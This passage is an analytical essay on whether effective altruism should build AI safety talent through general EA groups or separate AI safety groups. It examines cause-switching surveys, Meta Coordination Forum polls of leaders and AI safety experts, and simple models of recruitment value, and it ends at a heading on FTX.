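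*What just happened* takes the objection further, arguing that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI over the past decade and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning as a result. If so, MATS's ratio is less reassuring than it looks, because a job on a safety team can also help a company build more powerful AI.

Bergal answered that anyone who blames the movement for these companies must also credit it with the wider effort to prevent an AI catastrophe. She thought a world without the movement would have faced the same risks with less awareness of them and less time to prepare usefully. She also expected new recruits to speed up AI far less than earlier ones had, since so much money and talent now go into it for other reasons.

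Her last point is the most convincing for a student organiser. A few more graduates will make little difference to companies that can already hire almost anyone. But her point doesn't settle whether the earlier recruitment did good, and it is weaker for a programme that sends its best people to the leading AI companies. A careful organiser would check which jobs members take, and at which companies, before counting them as successes.

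### Is AI safety still short of people?

The case for direct recruitment was easier to make when hardly anyone worked on AI safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field grew from the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. Funding has also grown. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists $400 million in AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026.

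80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* attributes some of the field's growth to interest in AI models like ChatGPT, but argues that the field would have grown much less without deliberate recruitment. It cites the survey that Bergal describes, in which 60% of respondents named a programme or organisation that her team funded among their main influences. 80,000 Hours is one of those organisations, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Even if it is right about the past, a new recruit may add less than each of the first few hundred did.

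Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from AI safety research fellowships in 2026, around twice the estimated size of the whole field a year earlier. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. She describes a shortage of experienced people, including senior researchers who can supervise junior ones, heads of operations, and people who understand both technology and government. Recruiting more students will not fill those jobs soon.

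AI may also shorten the time in which new researchers are useful. One commenter on Bergal's post guessed that perhaps half of the people starting in AI safety over the following year would never catch up with the best AI systems at AI research. Another replied that these newcomers could do most of their good in other ways, such as helping others understand the risks. Bergal had often seen people, even some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. A third commenter expected large new donations, which would be of little use without people to fund.

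The fivefold difference in applications at MIT mattered more when the field needed almost anyone willing to join. By 2026, a group that persuades one professor to supervise AI safety research may do more for the field than one that fills another introductory course with undergraduates. The most relevant part of Jeyapragasan's case is therefore now his report that professors and graduate students preferred the AI safety groups, though he gives no figures for it.

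## What is the case for teaching general principles first?

People defend principles-first community building for two reasons. Some are unsure that AI is the most important problem, or think it may not remain so, and want a movement whose members can switch causes. Others think AI probably matters most, and that people who have learned EA's habits of thought will do better work on it. If a student leaves AI safety to work on malaria, an EA group can count that as a success only on the first view.

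### Learning from people who disagree

Robinson argues mostly from uncertainty. He thinks a community that spans several causes brings together people who would otherwise never meet. AI safety advocates, for example, have asked experienced animal welfare campaigners how to approach regulation and how to get AI companies to adopt safety measures voluntarily. He also thinks people question their priorities more when they see others who share their values reach different conclusions, whereas someone who joins an anti-malaria campaign mostly meets people who already agree about malaria.

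Robinson offers his own career as an example. A friend tried for years to interest him in AI safety without mentioning EA, and failed. Robinson was working at a start-up when the friend told him that Open Philanthropy was hiring. He had never heard of it, but he liked the idea of a career devoted to helping others as much as possible, and he took a research job there. He later managed grants for human health and farm animal welfare. At first he saw AI safety as a delusion of privileged people in the technology industry, who had found a risk that made their own work seem important. He changed his mind after many hours of talking to people who shared his values but disagreed with him about causes. They were often vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the global poor.

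So a direct pitch can fail with someone who later comes to take AI safety very seriously. Robinson accepts that other people lose interest during the philosophy but get excited about a particular cause. His friend was also making the argument before ChatGPT, when it sounded stranger than it does now. Robinson changed his mind partly because of a job at a large foundation, which a student group can't offer.

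### Who changed causes, and in which direction?

Robinson cites Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* to show that such changes of mind are common. Of the 1,944 people who answered the question, 42% said they now prioritised a different cause from the one they favoured when they first got involved in EA. Robinson infers that probably at least thousands of people have changed causes. The survey found about 810, so his estimate depends on similar changes among the many members who didn't take it.

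Most of these people had moved in a similar direction. Among those who described their original cause, 57% had started with global poverty and 11% with climate change. When respondents had to pick a single broad area, just over half of the switchers picked the long-term future, a category that included existential risk. Of the respondents who picked global poverty, 84% had never changed cause, while 55% of those who picked the long-term future had changed. The specific causes varied more. AI was the most common new priority among people who had started with global poverty, but most of them had switched to other causes.

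One would expect this if people heard good arguments for working on the long-term future and followed them, but also if newcomers gradually adopted the views of the people around them. Rethink Charity found that highly engaged members were more likely to have switched. This fits both explanations, because those members have read more of the arguments and spent more time with people who accept them.

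The survey also missed anyone who had left EA. Suppose 100 people join EA, 30 of them change cause, and another 30 quit without changing. A survey of the remaining 70 would find that 43% had changed cause, although only 30% of those who joined had done so. An earlier analysis, *Have EA priorities changed over time*, compared the same people's answers from 2015 and 2017 and also found signs of a shift away from global poverty. This method doesn't rely on people's memories, but it still leaves out those who quit.

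I think the 42% is good evidence that many EA members are willing to change causes, at least towards those that the movement's leaders already favour. Someone who wants EA as a safeguard against being wrong about AI also needs to know whether members would move away from AI if the evidence no longer supported prioritising it. The survey provides little evidence about that, because few respondents had AI as their original cause in 2019.

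### Insurance against picking the wrong cause

An example with invented numbers shows when this kind of flexibility is worth having fewer recruits. Suppose two programmes cost the same. The AI programme recruits 100 people, who stay in AI safety whatever happens. The EA programme recruits fewer people, who also start in AI safety but may switch if another cause becomes more important. Each person does 10 units of good while working on the most important cause and 2 units while working on the other one.

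| Programme | Good done if AI still matters most | Good done if the ranking reverses | Chance of reversal needed to match the AI programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI programme, 100 recruits, none switch | 1,000 | 200 | n/a |
| EA programme, 80 recruits, all would switch | 800 | 800 | 25% |
| EA programme, 80 recruits, half would switch | 800 | 480 | about 42% |
| EA programme, 20 recruits, all would switch | 200 | 200 | 100% |

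If the chance of a reversal is p, the AI programme does 1,000 × (1 − p) + 200 × p units of good on average, or 1,000 − 800p. The EA programme with 80 fully flexible recruits does 800 units whether or not there is a reversal, so the two programmes are equal when p is 25%. The last row treats the fivefold gap in applications at MIT as if it were a gap in recruits. With a gap that large, the EA programme matches the AI programme only if a reversal is certain.

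How many people would really switch fields therefore matters a great deal. Koehler argued in 2023 that EA makes switching easier because it keeps people in different fields in contact. It also counters what Koehler thought was a common and mistaken belief, that people can contribute to a field only if they have always worked in it. Members who treat their careers as open can be persuaded to join whichever field has the best case. If the movement split into separate fields, how people were first divided among them would matter much more, because later arguments would move fewer of them. But even a very open-minded machine learning researcher can't quickly become a vaccine specialist, so it seems safer to assume that half would switch than that all would.

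The movement could put most new money into AI safety and still keep enough EA groups going to notice when priorities should change. McCurdy pictured EA groups as places where people compare causes, and wanted those working on AI to keep ties with them in case their views changed. The insurance argument supports keeping some groups like this, but it doesn't show that there should be hundreds.

Several things could reverse the ranking. MacAskill, commenting on Koehler's 2023 post, suggested that alignment might turn out to be easy or enough other people might work on it. Koehler was also concerned about strange new problems that no established field covers, since EA had been good at starting new fields. Someone confident that AI outranks everything else will care little about these possibilities, and Koehler suspected that this confidence was the crux of the dispute.

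A movement also has to notice when the ranking of causes changes. One commenter, who worked on a research team covering several causes, thought that single-cause organisations have poor incentives to notice, because their staff share the same beliefs and they would find it hard to raise money after announcing that their problem had become less important. By contrast, Jaime Sevilla, who studies trends in AI, thought that people who talk about EA in the abstract can easily fool themselves into believing they are doing good, and that working on a concrete problem keeps them in touch with reality. Both can be right, because researchers doing concrete work will find out that a method has failed, but usually won't find out that they would have been more useful in another field.

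### How much time is there?

The value of flexibility also depends on when very powerful AI arrives. MacAskill argued in his 2023 comment that an AI-specific movement looks better if such AI arrives within ten years, and EA looks better if it takes more than 30. Over several decades, priorities have more time to change, a wider range of skills becomes useful, and EA members can recruit others who go on to recruit more.

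He thought that student groups were a partial exception, because most 18-year-olds would need at least five years before they could contribute much to AI safety. If the next ten years are critical, at least half of them will have passed before such a student is ready, which makes AI-specific outreach on campus less valuable. Another commenter replied that this may be true of technical research, but that students can help organise a petition or protest much sooner. Bergal has also seen university students do useful work within a year, which counts against his estimate.

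Ben West, replying to MacAskill, doubted that flexibility matters more when there is more time. He imagined a world in which the first sentient AI system appears only a year before people make irreversible decisions about it. In that world, EA could get people to drop what they were doing and work on the problem. If there were a century to prepare, the study of AI sentience would probably become an ordinary academic field without EA's help.

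In 2023, MacAskill wanted to keep significant weight on long timelines, but two years later, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he wrote of AI's "very rapid progress". As a 30-year wait looks less likely, his argument for EA gets weaker and West's gets stronger. But West's example is about moving quickly to a new problem that AI has created, so even someone who never expects to stop working on AI could accept it.

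### Could EA make people better at AI work?

*Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (Koehler, 2025) develops that thought. Koehler, then web programme director at 80,000 Hours, which had made AI its focus, wrote it as a memo for the Meta Coordination Forum and published it in September 2025. The view is Koehler's own, though it helps shape the web team's strategy. Koehler also values a community that might turn away from AI if something more pressing came up, but leaves that argument out and considers only whether EA helps AI go well.

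The memo starts from the premise that people know little about which work on AI will help. Koehler compares this work to a start-up still testing products, where adding money and staff isn't enough because nobody has settled what to make. Some plans, such as controls on advanced chips, have become clearer. But some concerns, such as people using AI to seize power, have surfaced only recently, and researchers are still working out what the problem is. People in the field therefore have to keep thinking for themselves and change course as they learn more.

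Koehler also thinks they need to reason explicitly about morality. It isn't obvious what rights an AI system should have, if any, or whether it would be good for the United States to win a race to build the most advanced systems. An experienced doctor can often act well without thinking about ethics, because medicine has had a long time to develop good habits, but nobody has comparable experience of a world transformed by AI. AI also offers a great deal of money and power, and Koehler thinks a moral community can help its members resist these temptations by rewarding them for doing the right thing.

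Koehler thinks EA seems like the best available fit. It teaches general concepts, keeps its goals open to revision, and has produced new moral ideas such as concern for invertebrate welfare. Koehler thinks rationalists are also flexible but care more about accurate beliefs than about doing good, and that the professional AI safety community tends to avoid big moral questions in order to look normal. A new movement devoted to AI might be better in theory, but it would take a long time to build and would probably fail.

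Koehler acknowledges that it would also be reasonable to bring more of EA's qualities into the AI safety community. I think this is the memo's most serious weakness as an argument about recruitment. If AI researchers need to think about ethics and revise their plans, an AI safety course could add four weeks on those subjects, and its students wouldn't have to join an EA group first.

Whether that would work depends on how EA has its effect, and people who read the memo before the forum disagreed about this. One, in a comment Koehler published anonymously, thought that teaching the concepts did little by itself, and that EA was useful mainly because it selected people who already liked such ideas and put them in a network, where they soon learned the rest. Someone else replied that 80,000 Hours often strengthens these inclinations as well as selecting for them. If EA works mainly by selection,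 four extra weeks won't turn an ordinary AI student into the kind of person Koehler wants. EA groups couldn't do that either, so the case for them would be that they attract the right people.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, rejected the claim that EA helps people resist temptation. She called EA's AI safety work "a talent program for Anthropic" and said that young members were afraid to disagree with those who favour working with AI companies. In her view, recruiting more young members would not teach flexible thinking. West replied that, in his experience, EA members did a disproportionate share of the unglamorous work. He estimated that they made up under 25% of the trust and safety teams at leading AI companies, but over 80% of the people on the scrappiest AI safety projects he had worked on.

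West's figures are impressions, and they don't fully resolve Elmore's concern. A movement can supply most of the volunteers for small projects and still send many of its most capable members to AI companies. David Manheim, another commenter, had a related worry that belonging to one friendly community had made people less willing to oppose those companies. Loyalty helps a community hold its members to a moral standard, but it can also make it awkward for them to criticise one another's employers.

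### Did EA produce good researchers, or just find them first?

Supporters of Koehler's view often point to the many leading AI safety researchers with links to EA. In a comment on the memo, Caleb Parikh of EA Funds wrote that almost all the people he considered top contributors to making AI go well seemed to have EA-type values. He named 13 people who had posted or commented on the EA Forum, including Neel Nanda, Buck Shlegeris and Ajeya Cotra. He admitted that there was "definitely some selection bias", because he knew a lot of people in EA. He also said that some of those he named wouldn't describe themselves as members of EA.

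Another commenter, David T, pointed out that the claim is partly circular. Parikh's idea of top work on AI resembles EA's, and EA organisations have spent years steering people into those jobs. Researchers who study cultural bias in AI or AI's effects on employment are much less likely to come from EA, and also less likely to appear on a list like Parikh's.

History creates a further problem, because EA and the rationalist community were once the usual routes into the field. Suppose that 90 of the first 100 people in the field came through EA, and that one in ten became a leading researcher whichever way they came. Nine of the ten leaders would be from EA, even though it had done nothing to make anyone better at research. To show that EA helps, one would have to compare success rates among people who entered at about the same time:

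- leading researchers who came through EA ÷ everyone who came through EA
- leading researchers who came another way ÷ everyone who came another way

Eli Rose, who funded both EA and AI safety groups at Open Philanthropy, made a similar claim in reply to Koehler. Rose thought people from EA were still outperforming others "person-for-person", for example in starting useful new research agendas. One of the anonymous commenters likewise observed that many of the people most excited about AI safety had kept coming from EA, long after this could have stopped being true. These arguments are better than a list of names, but neither Rose nor the commenter gave numbers. Parikh thought early EA might have attracted future leaders but that the movement might since have lost the ability to do so. The best test would be to look at researchers who entered the field after 2022, when there were more ways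 in.

Involvement in EA may also be a useful signal of someone's motives. Noah Birnbaum suggested in a comment on Koehler's memo that as AI safety becomes a route to status and power, it helps to know that an applicant cared about doing good, and had changed causes, when there was less to gain from it. This would work best for people who joined EA some time ago, because if employers openly prefer applicants from EA, ambitious students will have a reason to join it too.

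### What surveys say about local groups

Gledhill (2023), in *Why EA Community building*, wrote that 42% of respondents to a 2020 survey had mentioned local groups, a figure that often comes up in this debate. Gledhill worked on groups at CEA and wrote the June 2023 post for people who wondered whether EA groups still made sense now that AI safety was so prominent. The 42% who had changed causes come from a different survey with different respondents.

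Gledhill appears to be citing Open Philanthropy's survey of people doing or interested in longtermist work, which Rose (2021) described in detail in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*. One of its measures was the number of respondents who mentioned an influence unprompted when they wrote about what had increased their positive impact. A passing mention of a student group counted as much as a story about how the group had changed someone's life. Local groups ranked first or tied for first on the unprompted measures, but between fourth and seventh when respondents rated influences from a list.

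The survey was by invitation. Open Philanthropy chose 217 people whom it expected to do a lot of good, and who were much more involved in EA than EA members in general. Rose acknowledged that the survey was mostly about success stories. It therefore provided little information about people whom a group had put off. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which anyone could take, 25.6% named EA groups among the largest influences on their ability to do good. That question was narrower, so we can't tell from the gap between 42% and 25.6% how much the use of invitations affected the result.

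An influence that many people report may still have had a small effect. Respondents credited organisations such as 80,000 Hours with 60–70% of the impact they attributed to the items Open Philanthropy asked about, and groups and other places for discussion, including online ones, with 10–20%. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 44% of the impact credited to groups, or 53% when Open Philanthropy gave more weight to the people whose careers it thought most valuable. A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited. They may have benefited from being organisers, and running an AI safety group might have helped them as much.

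Rose estimated that most of the influences in the survey happened between 2015 and 2018, when students at most universities could not have joined an AI safety group. So the survey is evidence that EA groups helped people into longtermist careers, but it can't show that they did so better than AI safety groups would have, or that an EA group at a less famous university would do as well as the one at Oxford.

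Gledhill also wanted to keep EA groups because some talented people want to know how to do the most good but would never come to a talk on AI. Another reason was to have people with EA values among those making decisions when the most dangerous AI systems arrive, though preferably as a large minority. A field in which nearly everyone belonged to EA might rely too much on trust and ignore outsiders.

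A reader of *Why EA Community building* objected that many people drawn to EA will never be interested in AI safety or suited to it, and asked why anyone should fund EA in general if funders support EA groups mainly to recruit AI researchers. Gledhill replied that such people can still do a great deal of good. That is a good answer for someone who is unsure which cause matters most, but a funder who cares only about AI would need evidence that EA groups produce better AI researchers or reach people whom AI safety groups miss.

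In a companion piece to Jeyapragasan's post, which favoured AI safety groups, McCurdy gave EA groups' longer track record as one reason not to switch. The successful AI safety groups were then only about a year old. They were also at top universities and had unusually good organisers and plenty of money, so other universities might not be able to repeat their success. McCurdy also noted that almost everyone at a summit of university organisers had been influenced by an EA group, though one would expect that of people who run EA groups.

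McCurdy later became CEA's head of groups and made a slide presentation, *Rekindling the Fire*, to recruit organisers. It quotes Rose as saying that EA and related ideas often seemed to be the main driver of careers that had changed the world, in AI policy as well as in animal welfare and global health. Rose had spent hundreds of hours on the question and was surprised by the answer. In the same slides, Ryan Kidd of MATS, a former EA organiser, says he ran his EA group the way he leads MATS, trying to equip altruistic people to find their own way. His career supports the idea that EA organisers can go on to build the field of AI safety. But McCurdy picked these examples for a recruitment talk and had no reason to include organisers who achieved little afterwards.

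The most interesting testimony comes from Jeyapragasan, because it goes against his own earlier argument. In *Community building in effective altruism panel discussion*, a transcript from a 2023 EA Global conference in Boston, he said he had come to value EA groups more since writing his post. He was surprised by how many of the most involved members of his AI safety group were already in EA or got into it afterwards. He thought EA encourages people to take ideas seriously and act on them, which he considered rare. But the members who found EA afterwards had come to AI safety first, and he didn't say how many there were.

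## What did leaders and AI safety researchers say when surveyed?

Jeyapragasan could speak only for the groups he had seen. In 2023 and 2024, EA organisations put similar questions to more people: a working group convened by Open Philanthropy, two sets of guests at the Meta Coordination Forum, and a selection of AI safety experts. The largest survey drew only 41 answers, and the organisers chose whom to ask each time.

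### The working group of March 2023

Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy invited seven people to discuss whether the movement should shift its outreach from EA towards particular causes. The group of eight consisted of four people from Open Philanthropy, including Berger, two from CEA, one from 80,000 Hours, and MacAskill. They circulated memos, met twice, and gathered a little evidence on how the FTX collapse had affected EA's reputation. Each then gave quick guesses in an anonymous survey. Bastian Stern, who staffed the group for Open Philanthropy, published the results in *Update on cause area focus working group*. He wrote that disagreements that mattered for anyone's decisions had been harder to find than expected.

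The main question used a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 meant presenting all outreach in EA terms, 5 meant keeping the current mix, and 10 meant presenting all of it in terms of particular causes. Most answers fell between 6 and 8, and one member chose 3. Taken literally, a 7 is two-fifths of the way from the current mix to purely cause-specific outreach. If 60% of outreach used EA terms at the time, that share would fall to 36%. The members probably didn't have exact figures in mind, but most clearly wanted EA's share to shrink without disappearing. One reader was still shocked that the group agreed only that a "non-trivial fraction" of EA outreach deserved support, since that could mean very little.

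Members also rated specific proposals, with 0 for strong disagreement, 5 for neutral and 10 for strong agreement:

| Proposal or claim | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace at least one EA Global with a conference on existential or AI risk | All (7–9) | – | – |
| Replace every EA Global with conferences on specific causes | 3 (6–9) | – | 5 (1–4) |
| Take "EA" out of the EA Forum's name | 3 (6–8) | – | 5 (1–4) |
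| Stop using the term "effective altruism" | – | – | All (0–3) |
| Fund promising AI safety community building generously | 7 (7–9) | 1 | – |
| Stop funding EA group organisers | – | 1 | 7 (1–3) |
| 80,000 Hours should be more explicit about its focus on longtermism and existential risk | 5 (6–10) | 1 | 2 (2–4) |
| Much EA outreach understates its existential-risk motive in a problematic way | 6 (6–8) | – | 2 (3) |

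Stern had the impression that members backed the trial conference mainly to learn from it, and that they disagreed about whether it would be a good permanent change. CEA was already exploring the idea. Answers about conferences also depended heavily on wording. Everyone rejected a proposal that CEA should stop running EA Global in its current form, but three people wanted cause-specific conferences to replace it. Stern attributed this to the three preferring EA Global to no conference at all.

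Members rated the damage to EA's name from FTX and related events on a separate scale, where 5 meant moderate and 10 meant catastrophic. Their answers ranged from 3 to 6 and averaged 4.5. That fits with their unanimous wish to keep using the term, and with seven members preferring to avoid big media campaigns about EA for now.

The last row of the table is the most awkward for EA organisations, because the people who agreed with it ran or funded much of the outreach in question. But the statement combines two claims, so someone could disagree because they thought outreach was already candid, or because they saw no harm in not emphasising the motive. One reader was worried that anyone had disagreed, after so much discussion of honesty following FTX. The web director of 80,000 Hours replied that its website ranked existential risks first and explained why, but conceded that the front page and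 career guide could make this more obvious.

Readers also objected to the choice of participants. Nobody came from an animal welfare organisation, and one commenter thought the group should have included someone from a major organisation focused on the near term, such as Charity Entrepreneurship. A member of EA NYC, the New York group, wanted to hear from people who met newcomers in person. These absences matter most for the main question because none of the participants ran a charity that recruits through EA groups. Such a charity could lose out if outreach moved to "constituent causes" and AI safety received most of the money.

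### The 2023 Meta Coordination Forum

CEA surveyed a larger group before that September's Forum. According to CEA's *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2023* (2023), the organisers consulted Zabel and James Snowden of Open Philanthropy on the guest list. They wanted it to roughly represent the community-building work being done at the time, from fundraising for effective charities to recruitment for existential risk. All eight members of the working group appear on the public guest list, so the two exercises are not independent. The list also includes people who had argued for different approaches, among them Jeyapragasan, Gledhill and Koehler.

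Of the 45 people who received the survey, 41 answered, most of them in early August. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Average agreement was 5.4 both for doing most AI safety outreach without presenting EA ideas or assuming EA frameworks and for having separate EA and AI safety student groups at the top 20 universities. It was slightly higher, at 5.7, for getting many more people who are not into EA to work on AI safety.

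These leaders still agreed, with a rating of 5.6, that most EA outreach should include AI safety as a cause. Under that arrangement, a student could join an AI safety group without hearing about EA, but one who joined an EA group would usually hear about AI safety.

Respondents gave only mild support, an average of 4.7, to the statement closest to the whole dispute, that "we" should focus more on building particular fields than on building EA. Several asked who "we" meant, and several thought such questions set up false choices. Others said they were judging where additional effort should go, not how the whole movement should look. The proposal to replace all EA Global conferences with cause-specific ones averaged 3.1, so most of this larger group sided with the five working group members who had opposed it.

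Of the 45 people CEA asked, 39 answered this question. The six missing answers could not have reversed the group's mild preference for fields. If all six had answered 1, the average would have fallen to 4.2, still above the midpoint, and if all six had answered 7, it would have risen to 5.0. The survey is therefore good evidence of what its invitees thought, but much weaker evidence of what EA leaders whom CEA did not invite thought.

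One reader of the announcement could find only one attendee, Lewis Bollard, who worked mainly on animal advocacy. Another replied that hardly any attendees did community building for a single cause, and that many people who did this for AI safety had not been invited either. The organisers of national groups in the Netherlands and Germany also thought the list lacked people running groups like theirs. One of the event's organisers conceded that the balance might have been wrong.

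CEA let anyone answer many of the same questions through a link in its announcement, and 36 people did. Michel Justen, one of the organisers, thought these respondents were probably unrepresentative of the community and regretted not publicising the survey more widely. They gave building fields over building EA an average rating of 4.1, compared with 4.7 from the invitees. This gap does not establish that leaders were keener on fields than ordinary members were, because neither group was a random sample, and even if both had been, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time.

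In written answers, seven of these members said they wanted to keep a clear distinction between EA and AI safety, and five feared that associating the two would make the public or potential partners more sceptical of AI safety. Some compared the situation with animal welfare, where tension between advocates inside and outside EA had led to distrust. Others thought AI safety should be treated like any other EA cause, partly because people in different fields learn from one another.

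### The AI safety experts

Justen, Base and Li, all CEA staff, sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts at places such as OpenAI, DeepMind, Redwood and GovAI, and 19 replied. Eleven worked on governance and strategy and eleven on technical problems; three did both. All 19 were concerned about catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

A majority agreed that most EA-branded organisations that want to contribute to AI safety should drop the EA brand. Yet a majority also thought that, among equally talented people interested in AI safety, engaging with EA generally improved their work. The 14 answers to that question averaged 4.9, on what appears to be a seven-point scale. About five respondents described benefits such as better reasoning, taking risks seriously and sensible prioritisation. Others mentioned harms, including EA's association with cultishness and its tendency to steer promising researchers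 into abstract or unproductive work.

These two majorities are compatible because the brand affects how a government official or a professor reacts to an organisation, while engagement (in the survey's description, things like attending EA Global or being active in a student group) affects how a researcher thinks. An organisation could drop the name and still hire people who had spent years in EA groups. The experts' impressions of how outsiders see EA suggest why some might want to do so. Asked how people doing important AI safety work outside EA viewed the movement, 13 respondents averaged 4.0, with as many choosing favourable answers as unfavourable ones.

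Most respondents thought EA improved people's work, which is weak evidence for Koehler's view. Justen and colleagues warn that the results represent experts well known to experienced CEA employees, who are less likely to know people who think EA makes AI safety work worse. The response rate was also much lower than among the Forum's invitees. If the 40 experts who did not answer the question would have averaged less than about 3.7, the average for all 54 would fall below the midpoint. Respondents were also giving opinions about their colleagues, not comparing what people with and without EA experience went on to do.

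Governance specialists agreed much more strongly than technical researchers that AI safety needed many more people from outside EA. Technical researchers agreed most strongly that EA outreach should include AI safety. This could be because the two groups need to persuade different audiences. But each group had about eleven people, with three people in both, so a few unusual answers could also explain the difference.

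The experts disagreed about how much of EA's talent and money should go to AI safety. The organisers told them to assume that the share was 30%. Those who gave a number for the next one or two years suggested shares from about 20% to 100%. Some doubted that the field was using its existing resources well. Two worried that AI safety would become more closely tied to EA's brand if the movement put nearly everything into it.

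The experts said the field most needed more information security specialists, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students in machine learning. A campus group could reach some of those people, but only if it did more than run introductory courses for first-years.

### The 2024 Forum

By the next Forum, in September 2024, Robinson had committed CEA to a principles-first approach. According to CEA's *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2024* (2024), the event had two themes, EA's brand and its funding, and the organisers invited people who could make progress on them. *Meta Coordination Forum 2024* (2024) reports 39 attendees. Of these, 25 took a survey that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, ran with CEA and 80,000 Hours.

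In Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, most answers about AI safety resembled those from 2023. Respondents again supported separate student groups at top universities and AI safety outreach that did not assume EA. They agreed most strongly that AI safety should include many more people from outside EA.

The exception was a statement that "we" should promote AI safety ideas more than other EA ideas. In 2023 it averaged 4.5, just above the midpoint. In 2024 the average was more than a point lower, and slightly more people disagreed than agreed. The p-value was 0.002, so if the two groups did not really differ, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. Testing several statements makes a chance difference more likely, but the p-value is still only 0.016 after a strict correction for eight tests.

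So the two groups of respondents probably did differ, but that doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The public guest lists for 2023 and 2024 each have 31 names, and only 14 appear on both. Jeyapragasan, who had favoured AI safety groups, is only on the 2023 list, while McCurdy, Rose and the journalist Kelsey Piper are only on the 2024 list. Some guests each year preferred not to be named, so the real overlap may be larger or smaller.

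A calculation with invented averages shows how much a new guest list could do. Suppose that the 45% of people who came in both years averaged 4.0 each time, that those who came only in 2023 averaged 4.9, and that those who came only in 2024 averaged 3.0:

- 2023: 0.45 × 4.0 + 0.55 × 4.9 ≈ 4.5
- 2024: 0.45 × 4.0 + 0.55 × 3.0 ≈ 3.5

The average could fall by a full point without anyone changing their mind if the two surveys reached different people. An event about EA's brand might well attract people who don't want one cause to dominate EA, and Rethink Priorities also warns that the guest list may have affected the results. To tell whether opinions changed or only the mix of respondents did, someone would have to compare the answers of people who took both surveys.

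The absence of other significant changes is not strong evidence that views were stable. With 41 answers one year and 25 the next, spread about as widely as in 2023, the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a real change only if that change is at least about 1.1 points. Support for separate student groups could have fallen by half a point without the surveys detecting it.

The two surveys also differ greatly in the share of EA's resources that respondents wanted to go to longtermist causes. In 2023, they wanted about 74% of resources over the next five years to go to existential risk and other ways of improving the long-term future. In 2024, they gave longtermist causes 45%, near-term work on animals 24% and near-term work on humans 23%. The 2023 question offered four long-term options and two near-term ones, while the 2024 question had a single longtermist category and separate ones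 for humans and animals. People dividing up a total tend to give something to each option, so the change in categories could account for part of the drop, and the new guest list could account for more of it.

Attendees also rated outreach to different audiences, with excellent outreach to undergraduates at top-20 universities set at 1. The median rating was 7.5 for wealthy individuals, 5.5 for sympathetic media, 5 for current policymakers, and only 1.5 to 2 for other student and academic audiences. Some guests were invited because they worked in fundraising or communications, which may have raised the ratings for wealthy individuals and media. Still, the results challenge both camps, because much of their argument is about which kind of student group to run.

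Respondents had 30 minutes to complete the questionnaire, and two later said they had felt rushed. Some respondents to the 2023 survey had said the same, after the organisers underestimated how long it would take. One reader of the event summary objected that nearly everyone at the 2024 Forum worked at a large EA organisation or on community building, when much of the movement's good comes from people working directly on a cause. An organiser answered that this was the purpose of the event and that CEA ran other events for direct work.

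### Later rounds

In June 2026, the EA Forum's *Meta Coordination Forum* page listed several memos from the 2025 event, including Koehler's, but no published survey of its attendees.

In May 2025, *Community Polls for the Community* (Aldred, 2025) put many of the Forum questions to users of the EA Forum website. Most of the polls closed earlier than Aldred had intended. One commenter agreed in principle with separate AI safety outreach, because EA's core ideas are unlikely to appeal to most people, but feared that a field without those ideas would care about human survival and neglect the possible suffering of digital minds. Another thought that AI safety and global health would lose moral clarity and a source of talent if nobody invested in EA itself. Aldred also suggested giving about three of the Forum's 30 or so places to independent members of the movement, perhaps by election.

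CEA surveyed another group in February 2026, before its Summit on Existential Security, and 59 attendees let it publish their answers. It asked how large the risks were and how to divide resources among ways of reducing them, so the results cannot be compared with the earlier ones on EA and AI safety. One respondent argued that recruiting experienced people who could lead organisations was much more important than recruiting juniors. A critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a cluster of ideas, given them memos by that cluster's central figures, and then polled them. An organiser accepted that this had affected the results but thought the critic had exaggerated the effect, since many attendees had probably formed their views beforehand.

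### Which views held steady?

Responses to five statements can be compared across the two Forum surveys and the survey of experts. The 2023 figures for Forum invitees are average scores out of 7.

| Statement | Forum invitees, 2023 | AI safety experts, 2023 | Forum attendees, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety should include many more people from outside EA | 5.7 | Strong support, especially in governance | Strongest agreement of all |
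| Most AI safety outreach should not assume EA | 5.4 | Strong support in governance | Agreed |
| Top-20 universities should have separate groups | 5.4 | Majority agreed | Agreed, with very little dissent |
| EA principles should be a core part of the AI safety field | 4.6 | Divided | Agreed, but many were neutral |
| We should promote AI safety more than other EA ideas | 4.5 | Divided | Slightly more disagreed |

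The first three rows give the best evidence of a stable view. People in and close to EA's leadership wanted AI safety to recruit without requiring any interest in EA. The experts agreed, and the result held after the Forum's guest list changed. The evidence would be stronger if the samples had less in common. CEA staff helped choose all three, and many of the Forum's invitees said in 2023 that their organisations' priorities followed Open Philanthropy's to some extent.

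These surveys don't show what AI safety researchers in general think of EA, or whether leaders became less keen on promoting AI safety after 2023. They also don't show whether separate groups produce more or better researchers, because respondents were predicting what would work. Someone who wants separate groups can still want either kind to get most of the money. The working group in March 2023 and the Forum's invitees that August leaned towards particular fields when asked about that balance, and no published survey of EA's leaders has included the question since.

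## How did the scandals enter each side's argument?

Most of the AI safety experts surveyed by CEA staff in 2023 wanted EA-branded organisations that work on AI safety to drop the brand. The reputational argument for doing so has three steps:

1. The scandals gave EA a bad name among the people whom AI safety needs to recruit.
2. People who connect AI safety with EA will think worse of AI safety too.
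3. A separate name stops them from making the connection.

If EA's name puts students off, that alone is a reason to recruit under a different name. The rest of the argument gives AI safety groups a reason to keep their distance from EA itself.

### What did potential recruits know about FTX?

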